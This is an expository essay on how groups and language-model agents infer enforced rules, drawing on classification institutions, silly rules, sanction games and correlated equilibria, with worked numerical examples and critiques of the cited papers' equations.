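# How language-model agents can recognize which rules a group enforces: classification institutions and normative modules

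## What does it mean for a rule to be enforced?

Anyone who joins a group has to work out which rules its members will hold them to. Take a newcomer to a farming village with two chieftains. Each morning one of them, Ophilia, tells everyone to pick apples, and the other tells everyone to pick plums. On her first day the newcomer picks plums, and a neighbor scolds her for ignoring Ophilia. On the second day she picks apples, against the other chieftain's orders, and nobody minds. Both chieftains sound sure of themselves and appeal to the good of the village, so she can't tell from what they say whose orders are enforced. She has to watch how the neighbors treat people who disobey.

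Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, simulated villages of this sort and added newcomers that ran on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Their work goes back to legal theory and to a 2012 model of how ordinary people without police can come to punish the same acts, by the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. From 2018, researchers simulated groups of simple agents to study what pointless rules do in such a system. Since 2024 they have tested language-model agents, some with a "normative module", a component that helps the agent infer what a group enforces.

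### Announced, followed, enforced, justified

People use the word "rule" for at least four things. The order to pick plums is only an *announced* rule in this village, meaning that someone with a title has stated it. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, explain why announced rules and working rules diverge. Courts and regulators enforce rules through costly, error-prone procedures, and ordinary people do much of the remaining enforcement by criticizing or excluding offenders. Even a numerical speed limit needs interpreting, since it may matter whether visibility was poor or children were nearby. Some working rules are also never announced. As Sarkar and colleagues note, nobody in authority tells drivers to honk at a car that refuses to let others merge, yet everyone on the road could report that this is the norm.

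Now suppose that everyone in the village also starts work at dawn. A newcomer who watched only what people do would put early rising on the same list as apples. If she sleeps late and nobody cares, early rising is a habit, which is at most a rule that people commonly *follow*. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, on which people conform to a social norm because they believe that others will do so (an empirical expectation) and that others think it ought to be done (a normative expectation). The entry's example of a habit is morning tooth brushing, which nearly everybody does regardless of whether their neighbors brush or think others should.

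A norm can also be in force when few people visibly follow it. The same entry cites a 1972 study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving at the time. Hunters went out alone so they would not have to share a kill, and they avoided situations in which they might have to accept a gift. This avoidance is evidence that the Ik had a rule about sharing, though an observer who counted the few acts of sharing might have concluded that they had none.

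A rule is enforced when people who break it are likely to be punished. This is hard to observe in a group where everyone complies, because there is nobody to punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people of Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows, of which the men used nine. The treatment of one man who makes his arrows differently suggests that these practices are more than tradition. His arrows are 2.3 meters long, where the usual length is 1.4 to 1.7, and he uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialize with the rest of the village.

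The mockery is good evidence of an enforced rule, but it isn't conclusive. The ethnographers describe the strange arrows as one more sign that the man has lost his "Awá-ness", so the mockery may have several causes. The same is true of almost any sanction a newcomer sees.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to define enforcement in a simulated world. Let w equal 1 when the group's norm permits an agent's move and 0 when it does not. The sanction is ω = 1 − w, and the agent's reward at each step is its task reward minus λω, where λ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. Nothing in the simulated world blocks a forbidden move. An agent can walk out through the wrong door and receive the penalty afterwards, so it cannot learn what the group permits by testing which moves are possible. This setup is idealized, because every breach brings an immediate and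 public penalty, whereas real groups let some breaches pass and enforce their rules to varying degrees. The designers also ensure that at least one established member breaks the norm in every learning session, so that the newcomer has a breach to observe.

Whether a rule is *justified* is a separate question. Sarkar and colleagues told their agents that the village does better if everyone harvests the same crop, and it makes no difference which. The villagers therefore have a good reason to agree on a crop, but no particular reason to choose apples. That case is harmless, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and to norms that persist although they are inefficient and widely unpopular. People can also misjudge what others want from them. In one study, all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they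 guessed that only half of other landlords would. A newcomer who correctly works out what the village punishes may still think the rule is a bad one.

### Sanctions and the sources behind them

A *sanction* is any penalty that someone imposes on a person for an act, from a sharp word to a colleague who left the milk out to permanent expulsion from the group. It is *third-party punishment* when the act didn't harm the punisher. A driver who honks at a car that just cut her off is retaliating, but a driver two cars back who honks at the same car is a third party. Honking takes him a little effort and brings him no direct benefit, so it is puzzling that he bothers.

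To punish the same acts, bystanders need a common way to tell which acts are punishable. A *classification institution* is a source that sorts acts into punishable and not punishable for a group. A court, a chief or a council of elders does this formally, but an institution in this sense needs no building or office-holder. In *Alignment is social*, a talk on what human societies can teach AI developers, Hadfield (2025) includes the conversations in which colleagues decide whether leaving the milk out was okay, provided those conversations settle into a pattern that people can predict.

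Several such sources may compete, as the chieftains do. The *authoritative institution* is the one members actually use to decide how to behave and what to punish. If the building manager pins a notice about the milk to the fridge, but everybody ignores it and goes by what the longest-serving colleague thinks, the colleague is the authoritative institution in that kitchen. On Hadfield's account, a source is authoritative only because the members all know that the others will look to it when they decide what to punish. A title or a good argument matters only so far as it helps to create that expectation. The term doesn't imply approval, so it can apply to a gang leader.

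Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also distinguish between important and silly rules among those a group enforces. A rule is *important* when one person's compliance directly benefits someone else. The ban on speeding is important because drivers who obey it lower other road users' risk of an accident. A *silly rule* is one that a group enforces although following it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. Their example is a dress code that requires a head covering in public. Onlookers may take offense at a bare head and may punish it, but the bare head itself leaves nobody materially worse off. Li and colleagues give two more examples, the distance people keep from strangers and the words they treat as impolite.

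The label "silly" is deliberately jarring and describes the outsider's view. The Awá associate bright feathers with religious ritual and the world of spirits and ancestors, so to them keeping such feathers off arrows isn't silly. The word "discernible" in the definition also matters, because a visitor could easily misjudge which parts of a practice are useful. Smoking an arrow, for example, may well harden the wood of the shaft even if it does nothing for the feathers. The distinction between important and silly rules still matters to a newcomer. She might guess an important rule, such as one about sharing food, from what any group needs to survive, but she couldn't guess the rule about head covering that way.

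### What a language model cannot bring with it

A *generative agent* is a program that uses a large language model to interpret its surroundings and choose its actions. In each round of the simulated village, the software gives the model a list of possible actions and a plain-language description of what the chieftains announced, what the neighbors picked and who criticized whom. The model chooses a crop and may also say something to the neighbors, and the software carries out the choice. The neighbors, which researchers call background agents, follow fixed scripts. A sanction reaches the newcomer as a line of text, such as a complaint that it has been picking the wrong fruit.

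Language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing about manners, morals and law, but Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that they still have norms to learn when they join a group, because there are too many norms and they change too fast. A group classifies almost every act as acceptable or not, and letting people choose their own books is as much a norm as banning blasphemous ones. Norms can shift within a single interaction and differ from one small circle to the next. *SCENE* (2026), a test that places an agent in a group chat with a hidden norm, opens with some college friends who prefer to joke when one of them shares bad news. Someone who responds with earnest sympathy, which most written advice surely recommends, comes across as awkward and weird.

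Much of this is never written down, in training data or anywhere else. Li and colleagues describe a new member of staff at a care home who has to find out where she can walk without disturbing the residents, when anyone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Her colleagues may not explain the rules even when she breaks them. As Wynn and colleagues observe, people often punish by going quiet, keeping their distance or no longer cooperating, and the offender can't tell from any of these what she did.

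Training is still useful. A model that has read about a thousand villages can presumably recognize a scolding and guess fairly well that people who share food will resent someone who never contributes. But its training can't tell it which chieftain this village currently obeys, and a general rule from training can even get in the way. Hadfield gives the example of an image generator that has been taught by its developers that it is bad to draw only white men, and is then asked for German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would see that the rule doesn't fit, or would at least ask what the picture was for. Hadfield therefore distinguishes learning a list of norms from *normative competence*, the ability to infer what a group enforces from its institutions and sanctions, and to act on that. She thinks people have this ability in a very general form, and that someone placed in any human community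 in history could figure out how to behave there.

### Which source, and which behavior?

A newcomer who has to learn on the spot, whether a person or a program, must infer which source the group obeys and which behavior it punishes. From the scolding over the plums, she could conclude that the village forbids plums or that it obeys Ophilia. Either conclusion leads her to pick apples today, but if Ophilia calls for plums tomorrow, only the second will keep her out of trouble. Identifying the source is more useful whenever the rules change, provided that its instructions are clear and the neighbors keep obeying it.

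Many groups have no Ophilia. In the care home, the new member of staff has only people's conduct and reactions to go on, and she has to work out which act caused each reaction. The village newcomer could face the same problem. She picked plums, but she also turned up late, forgot to greet anyone and carried a red basket, and a neighbor who simply turns away has not told her which of these was the offense. She can narrow it down if she notices that other latecomers get a friendly wave and another plum-picker does not. The difficulty depends a lot on what the punishers reveal. In the village that Sarkar and colleagues built, critics may name the chieftain whom the offender ignored. In the debating groups that Wynn and colleagues set up, a newcomer who breaks the hidden norm receives only the words "No response."

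## Why do people who punish need a shared classification?

The neighbor who scolds the newcomer over her plums also has to work out whether the rest of the village will back her up. Suppose the villagers share a well. A farmer who draws only her share earns 10 a week, and one who draws extra at night earns 13. The second farmer has four neighbors, and each can cost her 1 by refusing to lend her a cart. If two refuse, she earns 11, so drawing extra still pays. If three refuse, she earns 10, the same as if she had drawn only her share. She is worse off, at 9, only if all four refuse.

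Now suppose that all four neighbors are willing to punish, but two object only to night watering and the other two only to letting goats loose in the orchard. Either offense raises a farmer's earnings from 10 to 13, and punishment by two neighbors costs the offender 2, which still leaves a gain of 1. Both offenses therefore continue, even though the neighbors keep refusing carts. If all four punished the same offense, they would stop it, and once farmers expected this, nobody would have to refuse a cart. Real disagreements are usually less tidy, since four people may all condemn stealing water and still disagree about whether watering a sick friend's field after dark counts as stealing.

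### Two buyers and a seller

In *What is Law?*, the draft of the model that they published in 2012, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) ask whether people in this position can keep order without police. In every period of their model, two buyers, A and B, each pay a seller a price P in advance for a good that is worth V to them, and the seller spends c to deliver it properly. With probability θ (theta) in any period, the seller has a chance to save c by delivering in a way that the buyer considers wrongful, which leaves her with a good worth nothing. She can respond only by boycotting him for one period, and she then loses the profit she would have made. A discount factor δ (delta), between 0 and 1, measures how much the players value next period's money relative to this period's.

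The paper uses only symbols, but numbers make the seller's choice easier to see. Let P = 10, c = 6 and δ = 0.9. Over two periods, a seller who serves both buyers properly earns 15.2. If he cheats one buyer and she alone boycotts him, he earns 17.6, and if both boycott him he earns 14. In general a lone boycott fails and a joint one works when

δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ),

and Hadfield and Weingast assume that c lies in this range.

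Each buyer therefore needs the other to boycott the seller over a wrong that did the other no harm. But A doesn't know what B considers a wrong. Hadfield and Weingast call a buyer's private standard her *idiosyncratic logic*. Such standards can be reasonable and still differ. A manufacturer who keeps no stock may find a delivery two days late worthless, while one with a full warehouse hardly notices. Others can't work out a buyer's standard with reasonable effort. She could announce after each bad delivery that the seller had cheated her, but this wouldn't deter him, since he couldn't foresee which deliveries she would object to.

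Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a *common logic*, R, a public way of sorting deliveries into wrongful and not wrongful. It comes from an institution with no power to punish. Their examples include the English common law, village elders who state the local customs, and the Archbishop of Hamburg. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014), a later restatement of the model, explains that the name "classification institution" comes from computer science, where a classifier is a function that assigns labels, as a spam filter does with email.

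R won't match either buyer's private standard exactly. Let r be the share of the wrongs against a buyer, as she sees them, that R also classifies as wrongful. Suppose she believes that if she joins a boycott now, the seller will avoid those wrongs from the next period on. Joining is then worth the cost if

r ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × [(1 − θ)V − P]/(θV).

The second fraction compares the profit she gives up during the boycott, (1 − θ)V − P, with what wrongs cost her in an average period, θV. With V = 20 and θ = 0.2, she gives up 6 and loses 4 a period to wrongs, so r must be at least 1/6. She will therefore support an institution that agrees with as few as one in six of her complaints, because she gives up the profit once but gets better deliveries from then on. If she were less patient, with δ = 0.5, r would have to be 1.5, so even an institution that agreed with her every time wouldn't be worth a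 boycott.

A buyer needs a higher r to start a boycott than to join one. In the 2011 version, A boycotts alone for one period, names R as her reason, and boycotts for a second period in the hope that B will join. If she thinks B has an even chance of joining, she needs an r of about 0.7, using the same numbers as before. So if an institution agreed with half of each buyer's complaints, either buyer would join a boycott the other had started, but neither would start one given only an even chance that the other would join.

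A threat to boycott must also be credible after the seller has cheated, when a boycott can't undo the buyer's loss and only adds to it. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the players' beliefs make the threat credible. If either buyer fails to boycott after a delivery that R classifies as wrongful, everyone concludes that R no longer suits her, and the boycotts end for good. A buyer who still benefits from R therefore boycotts to keep the order alive. Hadfield and Weingast prove that, given these beliefs and an r high enough for both buyers, joint boycotting is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing plans at any point, given beliefs that fit how the others play. The seller then avoids the wrongs that R covers but still commits those that only a buyer's private standard covers.

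The proof shows that such an order can be stable, but Hadfield and Weingast say they haven't modeled how a group chooses its institution. In their 2014 article, they call any stable state in which behavior follows the community's shared evaluations a *normative social order*. They use *legal order* only when an identifiable person or body states those evaluations and has certain "legal attributes".

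### The legal attributes

Anyone can declare some acts wrongful, so Hadfield and Weingast ask what attributes a classification institution needs before buyers will bear the expense of acting on its announcements. Each attribute is easiest to understand from what goes wrong without it.

| Attribute | What it means | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The classifications cover wrongs against everyone whose help is essential to punishment. | A buyer whose complaints never count gains nothing from boycotts and stays out, and a lone boycott doesn't deter the seller. |
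| Publicity | Everyone can see the classifications and the materials behind them. | Buyers don't know when to boycott, and the seller doesn't know what to avoid. |
| Clarity and uniqueness, under an "authoritative steward" | A recognized person or body settles contradictions and doubtful cases. | A reads the rule one way and B another, so A boycotts alone. |
| Stability | The classifications last. | A boycott costs money now and pays off over many later periods. If the rules may soon change, the payoff may never come. |
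| Prospectivity and congruence | Rulings apply to future conduct and follow from what the institution has already announced. | A seller who obeyed the announced rule may face a boycott anyway, so obeying doesn't protect him. |
| Generality | People can reason from principles or past rulings to new cases. | Nobody can list every future dispute in advance, so a buyer can't tell whether the order will cover hers. |
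| Impersonal, neutral reasoning | The same facts lead to the same answer, whoever applies the rules. | People have to guess at the judge's friendships and debts, and they guess differently. |
| Open process and public reasons | Those involved can present evidence and arguments, and others can follow the reasoning. | A buyer with a new kind of complaint can't get it considered, and nobody learns from the ruling how the next case will go. |

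Legal philosophers had drawn up similar lists before. Lon Fuller's 1964 list has eight features, and he thought that governing by rules with these features shows respect for human dignity. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model want their goods and don't care about dignity or fairness. Hadfield and Weingast include an attribute only if they think that punishment by ordinary people, who give something up to punish, would break down without it. They suspect that a government able to enforce anything it liked could do without most of these attributes.

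The mathematics supports some of these attributes better than others. Universality follows directly from the condition on r, because an institution that ignores all of B's complaints has an r of zero for her. The model gives less support for impersonal reasoning. With only three people, an oracle could decide by whim, provided that everybody could consult it before acting. This would hardly work for thousands of traders, which is a sensible reason to prefer rules that people can apply for themselves, but the model doesn't include groups of that size.

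Universality is also narrower than the word suggests. Hadfield and Weingast consider a third buyer, C, whose help the other two don't need. If A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant, nothing in the model prevents R from ignoring every wrong against C, so an order of this kind can be both stable and unjust.

It is less clear how much ambiguity such an order can survive. Suppose that each neighbor at the village well recognizes an offense with probability q and punishes whenever she does. The offender expects to lose 4q, so night watering stops being worthwhile once q is above 0.75, which leaves some room for missed offenses. But these neighbors punish no matter what they expect of one another, whereas each buyer in the model boycotts only if she expects the other to. She therefore has to predict the classification, expect the other to predict the same, expect the other to expect this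 of her, and so on. Something that everybody knows in this endless way is *common knowledge*. Hadfield and Weingast argue that because the order depends on common knowledge, it can survive much less uncertainty than any one buyer could tolerate by herself, but they give no figure for the limit.

Hadfield and Weingast also think some groups may have no workable institution available. Private standards may differ too much, officials may take bribes, or transactions may be too complicated to classify consistently. Even a well-designed institution can fail if people aren't sure whether others will follow it or stick to the old norms. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that many projects to build the rule of law went wrong because the organizers overlooked the social orders people already had.

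In *Law without the State*, Hadfield and Weingast (2013) use the model to reinterpret well-known case studies, including California during the gold rush, the merchants of medieval Europe, and medieval Iceland, where an official called the Law Speaker served as the authoritative steward. These cases are good evidence that people can have something like law without a central enforcer, but weaker evidence that the legal attributes made the difference, because reinterpreting known cases illustrates a theory more than it tests it.

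### Too many possible orders

People can threaten to punish each other later only if they expect to meet again. According to the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players in a game that repeats with no known end can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. They do this with *trigger strategies*, in which everyone plays their part and punishes anyone who doesn't.

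So the villagers could uphold a ban on night watering by refusing carts for a week, or for a month. They could also uphold a rule that everyone must wear a hat at the well, or a rule that leaves most of them badly off, as long as anyone who broke it alone would suffer for it. All of these are equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a village will end up with. Game theorists call this the problem of *equilibrium selection*. A farmer who follows one plan while the neighbors follow another will misjudge how they respond.

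Sarkar and colleagues treat the classification institution as the answer to this problem. Hadfield and Weingast think that selecting an equilibrium is only part of what is needed. It is enough for traffic, where a driver who knows that everyone else keeps right has no wish to keep left. But someone who knows whom to punish, and that others will punish the same person, may still prefer to avoid the effort.

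### The sanction game

To put the argument in symbols, Sarkar and colleagues begin with a game among several players, of whom i is any one. A strategy σᵢ (sigma) specifies what player i does in every situation, σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of all the others, and uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) is player i's payoff. Let σˢʷ be the combination of strategies with the highest total payoff, where SW stands for social welfare. Player i faces a *cooperation dilemma* if there is some strategy σᵢ for which

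uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢˢʷ) > uᵢ(σᵢˢʷ, σ₋ᵢˢʷ).

When everyone else does what is best for the group, player i can gain by doing something different. At the well, a farmer gets 13 by taking extra water and 10 by not taking it. Not taking it is best for the group if the extra water would reduce the other farmers' combined payoff by more than 3.

Alongside this game they set up a separate *sanction game* with the same players. Here player i chooses a classification function Cᵢ, which labels conduct in the first game as cooperative or not, and she can impose a cost on anyone whose conduct she labels uncooperative. An asterisk marks the classifications that players use in equilibrium. Let vᵢ be the cost that player i incurs in the sanction game, and let σ be the whole combination of strategies. Her payoff in the original game then becomes

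u′ᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(C*ᵢ(σ), C*₋ᵢ(σ)).

The sanctions resolve the dilemma if the tempting strategy no longer pays, that is, if

u′ᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢˢʷ) < u′ᵢ(σᵢˢʷ, σ₋ᵢˢʷ).

When all four neighbors punish night watering, v is 4 for the offender and 0 for a farmer who keeps to her share, so the offender ends up with 9 and the other farmer with 10. When only two punish, v is 2 for the offender, who still comes out ahead with 11. The definition has a small gap, because it is met if punishment makes any one tempting strategy worse than complying. It should cover every tempting strategy, since as written a village that stopped the night watering but ignored the goats would meet it.

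The sanction game also has many equilibria. Sarkar and colleagues propose that the institution addresses this by implementing a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept from the game theorist Robert Aumann. The usual example is a traffic light, which shows one driver green and the other red. Each driver does best to follow her own signal as long as the other does the same. In general, a device draws a combination of recommendations from a known probability distribution and gives each player her own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, after hearing her recommendation, expects to gain by deviating from it while the others follow theirs.

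In the sanction game, the recommendations are classifications. Sarkar and colleagues write 𝒜 for the distribution from which the institution draws them. Their equation (1) requires that, for an alternative classification C′ᵢ,

E[vᵢ(C*ᵢ, C*₋ᵢ)] > E[vᵢ(C′ᵢ, C*₋ᵢ)],

where E is the average over the other players' classifications, C*₋ᵢ, drawn from 𝒜. They explain it correctly in words: nobody can gain by sanctioning differently if everyone else follows the institution. The equation itself has two problems.

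The sign of v is inconsistent. Sarkar and colleagues treat v as a cost and subtract it in the transformed payoff, but equation (1) recommends the classification with the *larger* v. Read literally, this means an agent should pick the classification with the highest cost. Either the inequality should be reversed, or v should stand for a benefit and be added in the transformed payoff.

The other problem is that equation (1) averages over everything player i might hear, while a correlated equilibrium requires her to do well given what she has just heard. Suppose that the chieftain Ophilia calls for apples on half of all mornings and plums on the rest. A villager gets 1 if she punishes by the same standard as everyone else and 0 if she doesn't. On an apple morning, punishing plum-pickers earns her 1 and punishing apple-pickers earns her 0, so she should follow Ophilia. But averaged over all mornings,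 always punishing plum-pickers and always punishing apple-pickers both earn 0.5. The inequality in equation (1) therefore fails, even though following Ophilia is a correlated equilibrium.

A more generous reading lets C*ᵢ change with each announcement, so that following Ophilia earns 1 against 0.5 for either fixed policy. But this is the test for a weaker concept, the *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which a player decides whether to obey before she hears anything. She might be happy to promise obedience in general and still want to ignore one particular order when it comes. With v as a cost, the condition should read

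E[vᵢ(Cᵢ, C₋ᵢ) | Cᵢ] ≤ E[vᵢ(C′ᵢ, C₋ᵢ) | Cᵢ]

for every classification Cᵢ that the institution may recommend to player i and every alternative C′ᵢ. The vertical bar means "given that i has heard Cᵢ".

These slips are easy to fix, and the second doesn't matter if an institution always announces the same classification. It is harder to decide what v should include. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that a person loses something by sanctioning and so needs an incentive, such as the removal of a competitor or a reward from the environment. They don't derive that incentive from the sanction game. Without it, a villager does best to treat nothing as punishable, whatever Ophilia announces.

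### Why would anyone pay to punish?

Suppose that refusing to lend a cart lowers a neighbor's payoff by 0.5, because she loses the favor she would have got in return. She wants the night watering to stop, but she would rather others did the refusing.

People may punish because they like to see offenders punished, but that taste doesn't make them punish the same things. Hadfield and Weingast cite laboratory experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, and research in many cultures by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, which show that people will give up something to penalize wrongdoers without any immediate material benefit. But four neighbors who love to punish and disagree about water and goats will still fail to stop either offense. It's also hard to explain how such a taste could have evolved, since a person without it enjoys the same well-behaved neighbors and keeps her 0.5. The designer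 of a simulation can write the taste in by rewarding agents for sanctions, but then the simulation can't explain where it comes from.

Neighbors might also punish because they are afraid of one another. If the others take 1 from anybody who lends a cart to an offender, each neighbor does better by refusing. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that evolution can favor punishers who also punish non-punishers. But as they note in their paper's title, punishment can sustain cooperation "(or anything else)", so the folk theorem's difficulty remains.

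Hadfield and Weingast deliberately leave the punishment of non-punishers out of their model. It leads to a regress, since somebody must also punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and it is hard to give anyone a reason to take part without assuming that everyone else already does. They also point out that the buyers start with no common standard for when punishment is due. Before the neighbors can turn on someone for lending a cart, they have to agree that the borrower did something wrong. The regress seems less serious than the missing standard. Once a group agrees on who the offenders are, and only then, it can treat anyone who fails to shun an offender as another offender. If shunning means no more than a cold look, people may keep it up with little effort.

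Hadfield and Weingast prefer the explanation that people punish to signal their support for the order. A buyer who boycotts shows the other two players that R still serves her well enough to defend. With the numbers used earlier, she loses 6 by boycotting. If R agrees with half of her complaints, the order saves her 2 in every later period, which is worth 18 to her today, so she has good reason not to let the others think she has given up on it.

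This account doesn't require people to want to punish for its own sake, or to punish those who fail to punish. But it relies heavily on there being only two buyers, each of whom knows that the order collapses without her. At the well, too, four neighbors are only just enough. If there were eight, seven could still cut the offender's earnings to 6, and the eighth could lend her cart without putting the order at risk. The others might doubt her loyalty if they noticed, so she would still be taking some risk. Still, the incentive to signal is strongest in small groups, or where only a few people witness each offense. A large village probably also relies on anger and on fear of the neighbors' disapproval.

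The beliefs in the model are also unusually harsh, since a single missed boycott ends the order forever. Real neighbors would make allowances for illness or an honest mistake. They would have to make many more allowances if they often disagreed about what counts as an offense, because a failure to punish reveals a loss of support only when everybody agrees that punishment was deserved.

When an order works well, people also have few occasions to signal that they would punish a violation. If nobody has drawn water at night for a year, no neighbor has had to refuse a cart, and a farmer tempted to break the rule can only guess whether all four neighbors would still refuse.

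## How can pointless rules show whether important rules are enforced?

Suppose the village also requires a hat at the well. The rule protects nobody, but people often forget their hats, and each time the neighbors either scold them or ignore it. If the neighbors scold, a farmer tempted to draw extra water at night has some reason to expect that they would refuse her a cart for doing so. A farmer who fears losing her share of the water can use the same evidence to decide whether the village is still worth living in.

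Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the choice this worried farmer faces. They argue that silly rules make enforcement *legible*, meaning people can tell from everyday behavior how likely bystanders are to punish violations. The group therefore benefits from these rules even though no single one does any good.

### Victims, bystanders and scofflaws

Everyone in the model knows the rules, which never change, but no one knows how many members are *punishers*. Punishers punish every breach they witness, whether the rule is silly or important, and the other members never punish.

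In each period the members meet in random pairs. Each punisher first pays a small cost, c, to signal that she would punish, and her partner sees the signal. Chance then makes one of the two the victim and the other the bystander, and picks the rule that applies. An outsider called the scofflaw keeps the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if she isn't. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the scofflaw complies and loses 1 if he doesn't. Under a silly rule she gets 0 either way. (The payoff formulas in the paper don't quite match this description. Read literally, they pay a punishing bystander c instead of charging her.)

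Nobody ever carries out a punishment in this model, because the scofflaw can see from a signal whether a partner would punish, and obeys the rule if so. Members also learn from the signal whether their partner is a punisher, and they learn this just as well when the meeting involves a pointless rule about hats as when it involves an important rule about water.

Each member keeps two running counts, α for punishers and β for non-punishers, and estimates the share of punishers as α/(α + β). The starting counts represent past experience and define what statisticians call a *beta prior*. A member who starts with α = 30 and β = 20 estimates the share at 0.6, and meeting one non-punisher lowers her estimate only to 0.59. If she starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, her estimate is also 0.6, but the same meeting lowers it to 0.4.

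Before every meeting, she may quit the group for a payoff of 0. Leaving is permanent because she learns nothing new outside the group that would give her a reason to return. If we ignore c, staying is better than leaving when more than half of the members are punishers. She may still stay for a while if she estimates that slightly fewer than half are punishers, because a few more meetings could show that her estimate was too low.

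The *density* of silly rules, d, is the probability that a silly rule governs a given meeting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add silly meetings to the important ones without replacing any, so at d = 0.9 a member has ten meetings in the time that a member of a group without silly rules has one. To keep the important meetings equally valuable in both groups, they adjust the discount factor, here written γ and applied from one meeting to the next:

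γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 without silly rules, it becomes 0.99 at d = 0.9, because the next meeting now comes sooner.

When signaling is free, this arrangement lets members learn at almost no risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a member who watches 1/√(1 − d) meetings and then makes a final decision. At d = 0.99, she watches 10 meetings, of which an average of 0.1 involve an important rule. At d = 0.9999, she watches 100 meetings, and the average falls to 0.01. As d approaches 1, her estimate of the share of punishers approaches the true share and her risk approaches zero, so in the limit she would get no benefit from being told the share in advance. The proof covers only this limit with free signals, so they used simulations to study other cases.

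### A thousand groups of a hundred

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups for each setting, and each group began with 100 members. They measured time in *timesteps*, each long enough for one important meeting per member on average, and counted a group as surviving while it had at least two members. They compared three situations.

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Starting counts | Effect of more silly rules |
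|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 0.6 | 30 and 20 | Groups lose more members and collapse more often, especially when signaling is expensive |
| Shaken confidence | 0.6 | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups survive more often and keep more members, if signaling is cheap |
| Real shortage of punishers | 0.4 | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups collapse sooner, if signaling is cheap |

In the settled group, silly rules only lower payoffs, since members already know what they need to know. When each signal reduced the sender's payoff by 0.02, the densest groups collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest silly rules kept their size throughout. The payoffs explain why. With 60% punishers, a victim under an important rule gains 0.2 on average, and a member is the victim half the time, so she gains an average of 0.1 from an important meeting. If a punisher loses 0.02 by signaling at every meeting, she keeps 0.08 per timestep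 in a group with no silly rules. At d = 0.8 she sends five signals and breaks even, and at d = 0.9 she sends ten and has a net loss of 0.1. Non-punishers lose nothing to signaling, so they don't have this reason to leave. The punishers would therefore leave first, and the group would then be worth less to everyone who stayed.

Next, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the members less confident without changing the group itself. Members still estimated the share of punishers at 0.6, but were now so unsure of it that a little bad luck could make them leave. When signaling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups at density 0.9 still existed after 250 timesteps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and those that did survive lost most of their members before their size stabilized. The researchers call dense groups more *robust* in this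 sense, although even these groups lost about half of their members to unfounded doubts.

When only 40% of the members were punishers, members lost more than they gained by staying, so it was better to leave sooner. At a signaling cost of 0.0005, most of the dense groups had collapsed after a few timesteps, and the others took quite a bit longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the groups that collapse sooner as more *adaptable*. The word may be misleading, because these groups break up faster without changing their rules or recruiting new punishers. A fast breakup is good for members who can leave for a payoff of 0, but much less so for a farmer whose only field is in the village.

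Robustness and adaptability both come from having more observations here. After ten important meetings, a member of a group without silly rules has seen ten partners. If 60% of members are punishers, there is about a 17% chance that fewer than half of those ten were. With a silly-rule density of 0.9, she has seen a hundred partners by then, and the chance that fewer than half were punishers drops to about 2%. If only 40% of members are punishers, the chance of her wrongly concluding that most are falls by the same amount. She is therefore less likely to leave a good group by mistake or linger in a bad one.

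The benefit therefore comes from the extra meetings and has little to do with the silliness of the rules. If meetings about hats replaced meetings about water, a member would see just as many partners and learn no more. Important rules would work equally well if people had to deal with them ten times as often. But a group can add as many silly rules as it likes without putting anyone at risk, whereas it can't create more opportunities for theft to find out who objects.

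A weakness in the argument is that the signals may be easy to fake. Silly rules help only when c, the loss from sending a signal, is small, and at 0.0005 it is one two-thousandth of what a victim stands to lose. Anybody can normally fake a signal that takes so little to send, so a non-punisher could easily pose as a punisher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, and cite work by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles on how signaling can stop non-punishers from free riding. The argument may hold up better for real scolding, since the person scolded can answer back.

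### From a bare head to stolen water

Villagers see actual breaches, so we can also work the inference with these. The following numbers are only an illustration. A newcomer thinks it equally likely that the village enforces its rules and that it doesn't. If it does, someone punishes a given breach with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, an irritable neighbor might still do so, with probability 0.2. After she sees one punished breach, her belief that the village enforces its rules becomes

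(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82,

and after two it is about 0.95. If the first breach she sees goes unpunished, her belief drops from 0.5 to 0.11.

An unpunished breach therefore counts for more than a punished one, since it divides the odds of enforcement by 8, while a punished breach multiplies them by 4.5. If a newcomer sees two people scolded for bare heads and then a third go unscolded, her estimated probability of enforcement falls back to 0.72. In a village where people forget their hats every day, she would learn within a week whether rules are enforced, but she might wait years to see how the village treats a water thief.

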